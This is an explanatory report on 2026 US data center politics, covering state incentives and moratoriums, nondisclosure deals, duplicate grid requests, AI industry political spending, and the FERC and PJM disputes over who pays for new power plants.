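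States outside the agreement can also undermine it. If Ohio and Pennsylvania both stopped offering tax breaks, Indiana could still offer them and win projects from both. An agreement among a few states works best when companies care a lot about being in that region, and data center developers often don't.

AI Now wants Congress to end the bidding by making data centers ineligible for all state and local incentives. A federal rule would bind every state at once, as the European Union's state aid rules bind its members. It would also stop a poor state from using a tax break to make up for real disadvantages, and supporters of fast construction would worry about losing projects to the Persian Gulf. But for data centers that companies would build in the United States anyway, the rule would leave more money with the public with little harm.

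Politicians' own incentives also used to discourage restraint. Research that Miklian cites suggests that voters judge incumbents partly by whether they attract corporate headquarters. A governor could take credit for a new data center right away, while the cost of the tax break appeared years later in a budget report. Once data centers became unpopular, governors had a reason to stop bidding whether or not their neighbors did.

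### From bidding to refusing

The share of state data center bills that offer incentives has fallen quickly. Tim Bernard, who tracks these bills for an environmental justice group called the Halt the Harm Network, reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that about 98 of 308 bills from the previous few years, or 32%, offered or increased incentives. In the 2026 legislatures, whose sessions in some states began in early 2025, about 54 of 473 did, or 11%, and some of those reward companies for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat. Almost 90% of the newer bills try to address, or at least investigate, problems that data centers cause.

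Part of the drop is probably because states that already have an exemption don't need to introduce one. Most bills also fail, but those that passed show the same shift away from incentives. By the end of July 2026, the 2026 legislatures had enacted 47 measures, of which 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut back incentives and only two increased them. Both of the increases dated from April 2025.

A state can end a tax break and still want data centers. In fact, a state that keeps all the tax from a data center has more reason to want one than a state that gives back 90 percent. Virginia's dispute over its exemption was about how much data centers should pay, and it was serious enough that the legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget, according to the National Taxpayers Union. A moratorium is closer to a refusal. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center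 pause*, reports that by late October at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide data center ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it didn't exempt a locally popular project. Her objection illustrates a drawback that supporters of statewide bans seldom mention: the bans also bind towns that want a data center.

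### What New York paused

In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and did not want to be inhospitable to a growing industry. On July 14 she imposed a moratorium that is narrower and less certain than the one-year pause on data centers people usually call it.

Hochul acted by executive order, without waiting for a law. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that Executive Order 62 requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to pause certain permit applications. The order covers data centers that can use 50 MW or more, but exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It applies only to permits that officials have discretion to refuse, so a project that needs only routine registrations can continue. It does not affect local permits or applications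 that the department declared complete before July 14.

The order lasts until another state agency finishes a study of data centers' effects on electricity, water, air and noise. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It would impose a one-year halt on state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more and create separate electricity and water rates for them. It would also require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, which could affect sites already in operation (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order.

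*New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on December 2, while supporters rallied for her signature. She has until the end of the year to decide. The law firm Hodgson Russ thought in July that a veto was likely because the order had taken the bill's place. The bill passed 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, just above the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). But New York's legislators rarely override a governor, and a veto in late December would leave them almost no time before their term ends.

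Hochul is using the pause to raise what developers pay to build in a community, and she does not want to keep the industry out permanently. Her administration suggests that host communities get $1 million in benefits per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50 MW data center, which is about 2% of the cost to build one by Epoch AI's ratios. Saline Township's one-time payments come to about $10,000 per megawatt, a hundredth as much, though the township also expects yearly tax revenue.

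A common price could stop towns from undercutting one another, but New York's figure is only guidance, so a town that badly wants a project can still accept less, and a developer can still compare offers from several towns. Hochul has also discussed ending the state's own sales tax break for data centers, which the Rockland County Business Journal notes would require legislation.

New York's pause could also affect its neighbors. As of May 2026, data centers had requested nearly 12 GW of power from the state's grid operator. Many of those requests are probably speculative, but if projects needing 3 GW moved to Pennsylvania or New Jersey, they would increase PJM's latest capacity shortfall of 6.8 GW by almost half. The price cap would limit the effect on bills for now, but not on reliability.

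### Do refusals move projects or prevent them?

In the AI Now Institute's Memphis example, xAI expanded across the state line rather than relocating. It kept its computers in Memphis but installed gas turbines to power them at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and later chose Southaven for another data center. Opposition in Memphis may have influenced these choices, but so may the old plant's existing gas supply. The exhaust still reaches Memphis, and Tennessee's regulators have no authority over turbines in Mississippi.

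Nobody seems to have measured how often canceled projects reappear elsewhere. By October 2026, developers had canceled 95 of the 898 projects that Miklian followed, but the records do not show which of those 95 moved to another location. Miklian writes that "hundreds" of projects have been stopped or relocated, and acknowledges that separating the two groups will take longer.

A canceled project may also have been one of several proposals the developer had made for the same data center, each with its own request for power. If a town votes down a site that the developer was going to drop anyway, the vote neither prevents a data center nor moves one to a neighboring town. Counts of canceled projects therefore probably exaggerate both how much construction local opposition prevents and how much it moves elsewhere.

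Through 2026, local refusals do not seem to have reduced national construction much. The largest companies kept raising their spending while hundreds of local governments adopted restrictions. This is weak evidence, because most of that spending is on chips. Many of the buildings now going up also got their permits before the backlash, so a large effect would appear only after a delay.

The answer should also change as restrictions spread, because few sites have land, fiber and several hundred megawatts of spare grid capacity. If the places that refuse include most of those, a developer has to wait or build a new power plant. Statewide moratoriums matter more than county ones for this reason, since a developer cannot get around them by moving 20 miles. (It could still move from New York to Pennsylvania.)

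To measure displacement, researchers would have to follow each developer's requests for power across utilities and state lines after a refusal. If the developer asked for a similar amount of power elsewhere within a year, the project probably moved. Utilities hold most of this information but rarely publish it.

### States that overrule towns, and states that back them

States give towns their power over land use and can take it away. West Virginia did this in April 2025 with House Bill 2014, which stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centers that the state certifies. The host county keeps only 30% of the property tax from these data centers, while 50% goes to a fund for cutting the state's income tax.

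West Virginia solved the example's problem of a town refusing a project worth more to everyone else. It did so by taking away the town's choice and most of its reward, while leaving it with all the noise. With this law, the state is also competing against other states for developers. A developer choosing between West Virginia and Ohio now knows that no West Virginia county can use zoning to block its project, which may be worth more to a company in a hurry than a tax break.

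Other states limit local refusals through older laws not written for data centers. New Jersey's land use law lets towns adopt development moratoriums only in response to an imminent danger to health, and for no more than six months. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so projects outside city limits often need no rezoning that residents could oppose.

Minnesota law, by contrast, expressly lets cities freeze development for up to a year while they study new rules. New York's highest court ruled in 2014 that towns could use zoning to keep out fracking, and Hochul's order leaves their power over data centers intact. Some of the bills Bernard tracks go further by giving local governments guidance on adopting a pause, supplying model zoning rules, or limiting the confidentiality agreements that keep residents from hearing about a project.

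Legislatures may still reverse course when local bans begin to block projects they want. In the November election, voters in several Ohio towns restricted data centers. The next day, Policy Matters Ohio, the research group that published Halbert's article, warned that bills in the legislature's final weeks could make data centers harder to regulate.

Michigan has a compromise for large wind and solar projects. Under a 2023 law, a developer can ask the state's utility commission for approval if local rules are too restrictive, but must pay the host community $2,000 per megawatt. This lets the state approve projects that benefit everyone while compensating the host. At that rate, however, Saline Township would have received less than $3 million for its data center, a fifth of what it got by settling a lawsuit. A state that wants to overrule towns without angering them would have to offer much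 more, and would have to find the money while other states were still giving up money to attract data centers.

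## Why companies do not restrain themselves

The companies that collect rival offers from states also compete with one another for electricity, land and chips. A company that holds back bears the full loss, while its competitors share the benefit.

### Five requests for one building

Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data center, and each utility has a one-in-three chance of connecting it on time. A request to one utility will probably fail, but if the developer asks five and their chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. At $100,000 per request, the four extra requests cost $400,000, which is trivial for a project worth billions. But all five utilities are now planning for 500 MW each, and 2,000 MW of that is for data centers that will never be built.

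Developers sometimes send identical requests for grid connections to several utilities in case the local grid cannot carry the load at one of the sites, according to the law firm White & Case. RTO Insider cites a former Google senior director's estimate that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction. In Texas, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, a company could join the line just by filling out a form. Requests there reached hundreds of gigawatts, while the state's demand has peaked at around 85 GW in recent summers. Texas regulators have since worked on a process to separate mature projects from speculative ones.

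The extra requests hurt developers with serious projects, who have to wait while the utility studies the others. AEP Ohio was so overwhelmed by requests that it stopped signing up new data centers for more than two years. The extra requests also hurt households, since PJM's customers already pay higher capacity charges because of data centers that nobody has built.

AEP Ohio's list shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW when it began charging for studies, and to 5.6 GW when developers had to sign contracts backed by collateral. According to figures from New Project Media, developers signed contracts for 49% of the capacity they had asked the utility to study in central Ohio (4,842 of 9,808 MW), but only 25% in the rest of its territory (800 of 3,215 MW). The sites outside central Ohio may more often have been backups, although one or two large projects could account for the difference.

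The contract filters out duplicate requests much better than the fee does. A developer can easily pay for five studies, but signing five contracts would commit it to years of minimum charges at five sites, so it has to choose among them.

PJM used to trim utilities' forecasts only slightly, according to RTO Insider, but it has since become stricter. Only "firm" projects, those with a formal commitment behind them, may now affect the capacity auction (PJM (2025)). PJM also assumes that a data center takes at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70% of the capacity requested, unless the utility can support a higher figure. In January, PJM's board ordered further improvements in time for the 2027 forecast (PJM (2026)).

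These rules discount doubtful projects, but they do not show whether a developer with a request in Ohio has made the same one in Texas. At a discussion recorded by NARUC, the national association of state utility commissioners, one commissioner proposed a confidential clearinghouse, perhaps run by a grid operator or FERC. It would have access to information covered by companies' confidentiality agreements, remove duplicate requests and tell states how much demand to expect, without publishing anyone's plans. Nobody there said one was being developed. Developers could in principle create one themselves and all wait less, but each would have to give up its backup requests and trust its rivals to disclose theirs.

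### Secret deals

The same agreements keep projects hidden from residents. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Once a project is public, landowners who learn that the buyer is a technology giant ask for more money, rivals may go after the same site, and opponents have more time to organize. Some companies also conceal their role by using a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. In 2017, Facebook, now Meta, arranged its data center in New Albany, Ohio, as Sidecat LLC.

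Applied Digital, whose project surprised residents of Harwood, North Dakota, is starting construction on a $3.6 billion data center campus in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) traces the deal through public records. State economic development officials signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in December 2024, under code names such as "Project Lightning". At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal also signed. The board approved the deal in April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials told residents an environmental study had found negligible effects, then admitted they would not release it.

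Nondisclosure agreements are common in data center development. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his research partner found them in at least 25 of 31 cases in Virginia. Michigan Public describes the 31 as projects, while AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* describes them as localities. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that agreements covered four of Wisconsin's seven major projects, and that some officials knew of a project more than a year before the public did. In Hermantown, Minnesota, much of what residents know about "Project Loon" came from an environmental group's records request, according to Route Fifty (2025).

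One company's secrecy probably hurts the others, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. People who have read about Boyce have reason to doubt the next developer, even one that has hidden nothing. Secretive siting was also among the most common complaints in Koyama and colleagues' study of Reddit.

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that he would love to get away from NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people". He said the main reason for them is securities law. A new campus can move a listed company's share price, so an official who knows about it and trades the shares could break insider trading rules without realizing it. This concern is legitimate, but it does not make long secrecy necessary. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data center from Hut 8, another listed company, and the parish president signed no NDA. The parish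 put the contract, land appraisals and water and power agreements on its website. Hut 8 did not pull out, though residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks.

#### Laws against the agreements

*US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to ban these agreements, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure. Business groups opposed the bills.

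Florida Governor Ron DeSantis wanted to ban data center NDAs, and the state Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) contained a section on them. The House would not agree, as Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) reports, and the final law still lets a company keep its plans confidential for a year. It removes the option of a second year for data centers, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

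Governor Shapiro's August order bans nondisclosure agreements for data center projects only at agencies under his control, so a Pennsylvania township can still sign one (Spotlight PA, 2026). The state's summary, that the order "prohibits the use of nondisclosure agreements for data center projects", is too broad (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2026). Pima County, Arizona, has a simpler rule, under which an agreement expires 90 days before officials vote. That would give residents far more notice than the median of 12 days that Miklian found in local news coverage.

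#### Microsoft drops them

In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments and end its existing ones. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* reports that Microsoft is the first major technology company to do this and that others are reconsidering. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* reserves the company's right to protect trade secrets, such as the security details in a building permit. It also says the company buys land before it designs a data center, so it may not be able to tell residents much at first. The policy covers local governments and does not mention utilities, so it may not help grid operators find duplicate requests.

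Microsoft acted without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that secrecy had begun to do more harm than good even to the company keeping the secret. The city of Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA and later put the proposed data center on hold anyway (Wisconsin Watch (2026)). If other developers reach the same conclusion, secrecy will decline without a law. But a small company that needs cheap land and has no reputation to protect may still prefer secrecy.

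### The race for compute

Companies would give up much more by building fewer data centers than by announcing them earlier. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly.

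It makes sense for a single company to risk building too much. If it does, it can rent out the spare capacity or slow down the next year, but if it builds too little, it may permanently lose customers and researchers to a rival. Its rivals make the same calculation, so each company's spending raises what the others think they need. They also bid against one another for scarce turbines and transformers. Some of the spending benefits customers, who get more and cheaper AI. Whatever a company spends only to keep its place is wasted, but outsiders have no good way to estimate how much that is.

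American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so a private deal among Amazon, Google and Microsoft to cap data center construction would probably be illegal, even if it reduced strain on the power grid.

In 2026, people inside the industry asked governments for common rules on AI development itself. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

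Amodei was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The executives making these calls resemble the two bakers who would both close on Sundays if each could be sure the other would. But an executive gives up nothing by saying this, and one who secretly preferred to keep racing would have good reason to say it too. Anthropic has gone a little further by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay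 would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, even a leading developer achieves very little by slowing down alone, which is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. Some of Amodei's proposals could do that, because a small developer would struggle more than Anthropic to pay for outside testing. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

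Amodei's proposals concern how companies train and test models, not how many data centers they build. A company could follow them all while building as fast as before. During a 90-day wait, its computers could still serve paying customers.

### What the political money bought

Reports on the 2026 election often put spending by AI super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, at $79 million. That total combines two networks with opposing goals, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

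Leading the Future is the network that defends data centers. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 congressional races. Its committee for candidates who support data centers, Building the Future, began running ads only in mid-October and spent $2.5 million, about 7% of the network's spending. The donors had put most of their money into fighting state AI laws, which they cared about more, while data centers became the industry's biggest problem with voters.

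The network's most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not clearly favor light regulation. The AI industry's two camps had spent about $23 million, largely canceling each other out.

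The network may also have wanted to frighten other politicians. It copied this strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose influence in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear that it can defeat them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that Fairshake keeps its success rate high by spending on candidates who are almost certain to win. AI committees were cautious too. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

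In the main exception, Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and won. Graham might have lost even without the industry's money, since Democrats did well almost everywhere, but the spending gave Andrews something to attack.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) goes further and reports that incumbents who favored AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it was published, Newsweek rated 13 as AI "boosters". This is weak evidence because Republicans lost seats for many reasons, and Newsweek's own ratings put the average congressional Republican on the booster side on data centers. Separating the effect of AI from that of party would require comparing these Republicans with more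 skeptical ones in similar districts. One of the 13 was Gabe Evans, a sponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act.

Two other groups try to persuade the public directly. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million on hand in August when it announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It does not have to disclose its donors. The Data Center Coalition runs ads in eight states through local groups such as Virginia Connects. The ads have nearly 54 million YouTube views in five of those states, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). Some of the ads claim that data centers pay their own energy costs. Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputes this, telling Moore that most deals brought to regulators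 do not cover the cost of new power plants.

Public opinion turned against data centers despite the ads, and voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Lobbying, which attracts less attention, seems to have worked better. Business groups helped defeat most of the bills against NDAs in the same year. Build American AI plans to expand its campaign as legislatures prepare for their 2027 sessions.

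### When companies do act together

Companies can cooperate when they share a threat. Seven jointly signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge after electricity bills became a political danger. Build American AI now praises Texas Governor Greg Abbott's policy of making data centers pay for what they use, even though Abbott had also paused new grid approvals. This suggests that the industry is not trying only to avoid costs.

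So far the companies have mostly agreed to spend money, which is the easiest concession for them because power lines and community payments are a small part of what a data center costs, and a company that pays for them can keep building. They have not agreed to withdraw duplicate requests or build more slowly. A company that did either would fall behind if another broke the agreement.

They have also cooperated to weaken a rule. In Ohio, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's Sidecat supported an alternative to the tariff that regulators adopted. Its contracts would have run for up to 12 years, but S&P Global reports that it would have applied only if the utility proved that its transmission lines were short of capacity. It also would have let a customer leave after year five by paying one year's charges, while the adopted tariff requires three. This would have made it less risky for a developer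 to keep a doubtful project in the utility's queue. The four companies may therefore have gained from losing the case, because a company with a real project gets power sooner when speculative projects leave the queue.

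## Why federal officials, grid operators and states disagree over who decides

Even if every speculative request left the queue, someone would still have to get power plants built for the real projects and decide who pays for the plants. Federal law splits that job among bodies that can block one another. In January 2026 the White House, the governors in PJM's region and PJM's board all called for an emergency purchase of new power plants, but it had not taken place by early December.

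### The line in the Federal Power Act

In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not raise the price one of its utilities charged a utility in Massachusetts, because the sale crossed a state line. No federal agency could regulate the sale either. Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal commission, now FERC, authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales, meaning sales to a company that resells the power. States kept authority over retail sales, power plants and local distribution lines. Because power mixes across PJM's 13 states, nearly all of PJM's high-voltage grid counts as interstate, even a line with both ends in Ohio.

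A house or a shop fits this division because it buys power at retail and connects to a local line. A big data center also buys at retail, since it consumes the power itself, but it often connects directly to the high-voltage grid. The state decides where it goes and what it pays, while FERC regulates the lines it depends on. FERC has had standard procedures for connecting power plants to those lines since 2003, but it had none for connecting customers because few were large enough to need them.

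Two Supreme Court decisions in 2016 clarified the line between federal and state authority. The first let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices, even if they also affect retail customers. The second struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a fixed price as long as the plant sold its capacity in PJM's auction, because the guarantee in effect set a wholesale price. The Court left states other ways to get plants built, including subsidies and state-owned plants, but they cannot replace PJM's auction prices with their own.

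### From the federal directive to the governors' letter

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked law to propose a rule to FERC. He wanted standard federal procedures for connecting customers with loads above 20 MW to the transmission grid. He also suggested studying a data center and a nearby power plant together, since the pair might need fewer new lines than either would alone. Wright asked for a decision by the end of April 2026, but FERC is an independent commission and decides whether to adopt the rule.

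The White House and the governors of the PJM states then turned to PJM with a Statement of Principles, signed on January 16, 2026, by most accounts, but a day earlier according to Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026). Wright, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and the governors asked PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants by September and offer the winners 15 years of price certainty. They also asked PJM to extend its cap on capacity prices for two more auctions, and to count a planned data center in its forecasts only if the developer had made a serious financial commitment.

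PJM's board published its own plan within hours, as Bloomberg's *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability* (2026) reported. Both documents called for a special purchase of capacity, better forecasts and faster studies of new plants. But the officials said PJM needed no further consultation before filing the auction rules, while the board thought its existing rules lacked detail and wanted to discuss the design with its members.

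They also roughly agreed on who should pay. Under the Statement, PJM would charge suppliers whose new data centers had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to cut their use in a shortage. PJM can bill only the companies that supply retail customers, known as load-serving entities. Latham & Watkins notes that state law governs how those companies divide the bill among households, factories and data centers. The governors therefore promised to use their authority to make state utility commissions charge the data centers.

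A few parts of the January agenda went through. FERC extended the price limits in April, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). In June it approved a fast-track review for power plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years, with up to ten applications a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). If all 20 plants were built, they would add at least 5,000 MW. The price cap costs plant owners money, but neither measure required one state's customers to pay a bill that another state's customers would avoid.

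The special purchase did require that, but the governors wanted more protection. In an April 9 letter, the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) asked PJM to charge new data centers directly if possible, and to ensure that consumers owed nothing if a data center defaulted or PJM bought too much. Under its proposal, new data centers would leave the regular capacity auction, starting with the auction for 2028–29, so that they no longer raised its price. Those that neither brought new generation nor paid for the special purchase would face mandatory power cuts in a shortage.

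Five Democratic governors, Indiana's Republican governor Mike Braun, and the mayor of Washington, D.C., signed the letter. The governor of Ohio, where AEP Ohio alone has contracts for nearly 18 GW of data centers, did not sign. The letter made an exception for states such as Virginia, where utilities own power plants and regulators have already created a separate rate class for large customers.

PJM kept new data centers in the 2028–29 auction all the same.

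### What FERC claimed in June

On June 18, FERC issued a "show-cause" order to each of the six grid operators under its full authority, rather than adopting Wright's proposed rule, which had drawn more than 3,500 pages of comments. In a show-cause order, FERC says that a grid operator's rules appear unreasonable and tells the operator to defend them or propose changes.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the one addressed to PJM, cites a forecast that peak demand in the region will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, of which data centers account for 30 GW. AES Ohio, a utility around Dayton, expects enough new demand by 2032 to nearly triple its peak. FERC proposed to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW at one site, connected above 69 kilovolts. (It is dealing separately with data centers built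 beside a power plant and sharing its connection.)

FERC told PJM to justify not having a clear process for applying and being studied, more openness about the cost of grid upgrades, a standard agreement to recover that cost, and special terms for customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained. Under these orders, FERC regulates the transmission service that a utility or other supplier obtains on the data center's behalf, and does not claim to regulate the data center itself. This keeps the orders within the federal authority set in 1935.

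According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC claimed exclusive authority over the rates and terms of that transmission service and over the studies that determine which upgrades the service requires. It said states would continue to regulate retail sales, decide which companies may make them, and control siting and construction. It declined to settle how far its authority extends over other aspects of connecting a large customer.

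| Decision about a large data center | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a developer may build it on a given site | Town, county or state |
| Which company may sell it power, and at what retail price | State |
| Which high-voltage upgrades it needs | Grid operator and transmission owner, under FERC's rules |
| What its supplier pays for transmission and capacity | FERC, through the grid operator's rules |
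| How the supplier divides those costs among its customers | State |
| Other terms of its physical connection to the grid | Unsettled |

This claim is narrower than the one Wright invited in his proposal, so it probably stands a better chance in court. Federal judges stopped deferring in 2024 to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so FERC could not count on winning a dispute over the limits of its authority.

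Consumer advocates from five states wanted FERC to go further, objecting that its order to PJM did not address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). An agreement to recover costs protects other customers if a data center leaves early, but it does not settle how much of a shared line the data center should pay for.

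FERC Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### The backstop

PJM calls its special purchase of power plants the reliability backstop. The 2027–28 capacity auction was PJM's first to fall short of the reliability target, and in a February working paper, PJM (2026) projected that the gap could reach 50 to 60 GW within a decade. PJM originally planned to run the central purchase in 2027. It moved the date up to September 2026 because waiting would have increased the risk to reliability, according to *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (Acharya, 2026).

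On July 31, PJM filed a plan to buy 6,831 MW, exactly the shortfall in the latest auction. Under the terms in PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), only new resources could bid, and they had to be running by June 2032. Winners would get contracts of up to 15 years, compared with one year in the ordinary auction. PJM would pay at most $555 per MW-day on average, almost exactly the price it estimates the latest auction would have reached without a cap.

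At that limit, the full purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. The net cost should be lower, because the new plants would also have to sell into the regular capacity auctions. If their auction revenue were deducted from the contract payments and capacity stayed at the latest price of $325, the net cost would be about $570 million a year.

PJM also ran a matching service so that data centers and new power plants could sign contracts. Each contract would reduce the amount of capacity PJM had to buy. This part comes closest to making data centers pay directly, and it avoids the federal-state problem because both sides agree to the price. But developers have reason to wait, which creates a free-riding problem on a scale of billions of dollars. If PJM buys the capacity anyway, the whole region gets a more reliable grid, and a developer who waited may pay only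 a fraction of the cost. In July, PJM's board decided that a voluntary framework gave too little assurance of covering the capacity shortfall (PJM (2026)).

PJM had to decide who would pay for the compulsory part. Its region consists of zones, most of which cover a single utility's territory. In its July 27 decision, PJM (2026) divided the cost among the zones by their forecast growth in demand and fixed the shares for 15 years. Suppliers within each zone would split that zone's share. Some utilities that provide their own capacity outside the auction were exempt.

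Suppose PJM had only two zones, and utilities forecast growth of 3,000 MW in East and 1,000 MW in West. PJM buys 4,000 MW for $800 million a year, so East owes $600 million and West $200 million. If the data centers planned for East open in West instead, East still owes $600 million every year. Unless the developers signed guarantees before they left, East's households and shops would pay for power plants that serve data centers in West.

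State regulators could require such guarantees, as Ohio's already do for the cost of wires. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depended on states protecting retail customers in this way (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In April, the governors had asked PJM to have the costs assigned to data centers, preferably by PJM itself. Each side wanted the other to do the hardest part, and PJM had the stronger legal argument.

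FERC froze the plan in late September, according to *Strike Two* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Marcellus Drilling News. By September 30, the day bidding was due to open, PJM had put the purchase on hold. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess", according to Utility Dive's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power* (2026). FERC cannot easily fix such a problem itself. When a grid operator proposes its own rules, FERC may accept or reject them, but a 2017 court ruling bars it from changing them into a substantially different plan. FERC can write its own rules only if it first finds the existing ones unlawful.

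The Energy Department then made a rare filing at FERC. It suggested that PJM "continuously track whether a project enters into service" or is delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the customers responsible for a new power plant would pay for it (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). In the example, this tracking would show that East's data centers had moved, but someone would still need the authority to change the bill.

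By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that a revised plan might therefore buy as little as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original target (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

The earlier forecasts may have contained duplicate and speculative projects, in which case the drop has kept PJM from signing 15-year contracts for plants nobody needed. But utilities also had a new reason to lower their forecasts, because each zone's share of the bill depended on its forecast. If East had forecast 1,000 MW instead of 3,000, it would have owed $200 million a year instead of $600 million, and the whole region would have shared any shortage that followed. Comparing the cuts with signed data center contracts in each zone would help show how much of the drop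 each explanation accounts for.

PJM had planned to announce the winning plants by December 2, before its next capacity auction. Instead, it faced calls to postpone that auction too, partly because its market monitor and state ratepayer advocates thought holding it in December would threaten reliability (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### The October rejection

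On July 31 PJM's board had also directed its staff to file rules for connecting data centers before enough power plants exist to serve them. New data centers that brought their own new capacity would get ordinary service, while others could still connect but would lose power first when supplies ran short. PJM called this "Interim Resource Adequacy Service".

Data centers take perhaps two years to build and gas plants take much longer, so making every data center wait for a plant would slow construction badly, but letting them all connect without waiting would put everyone's supply at risk. Under PJM's plan, a data center could open early and accept the risk itself, probably by running backup generators for a limited number of hours each year.

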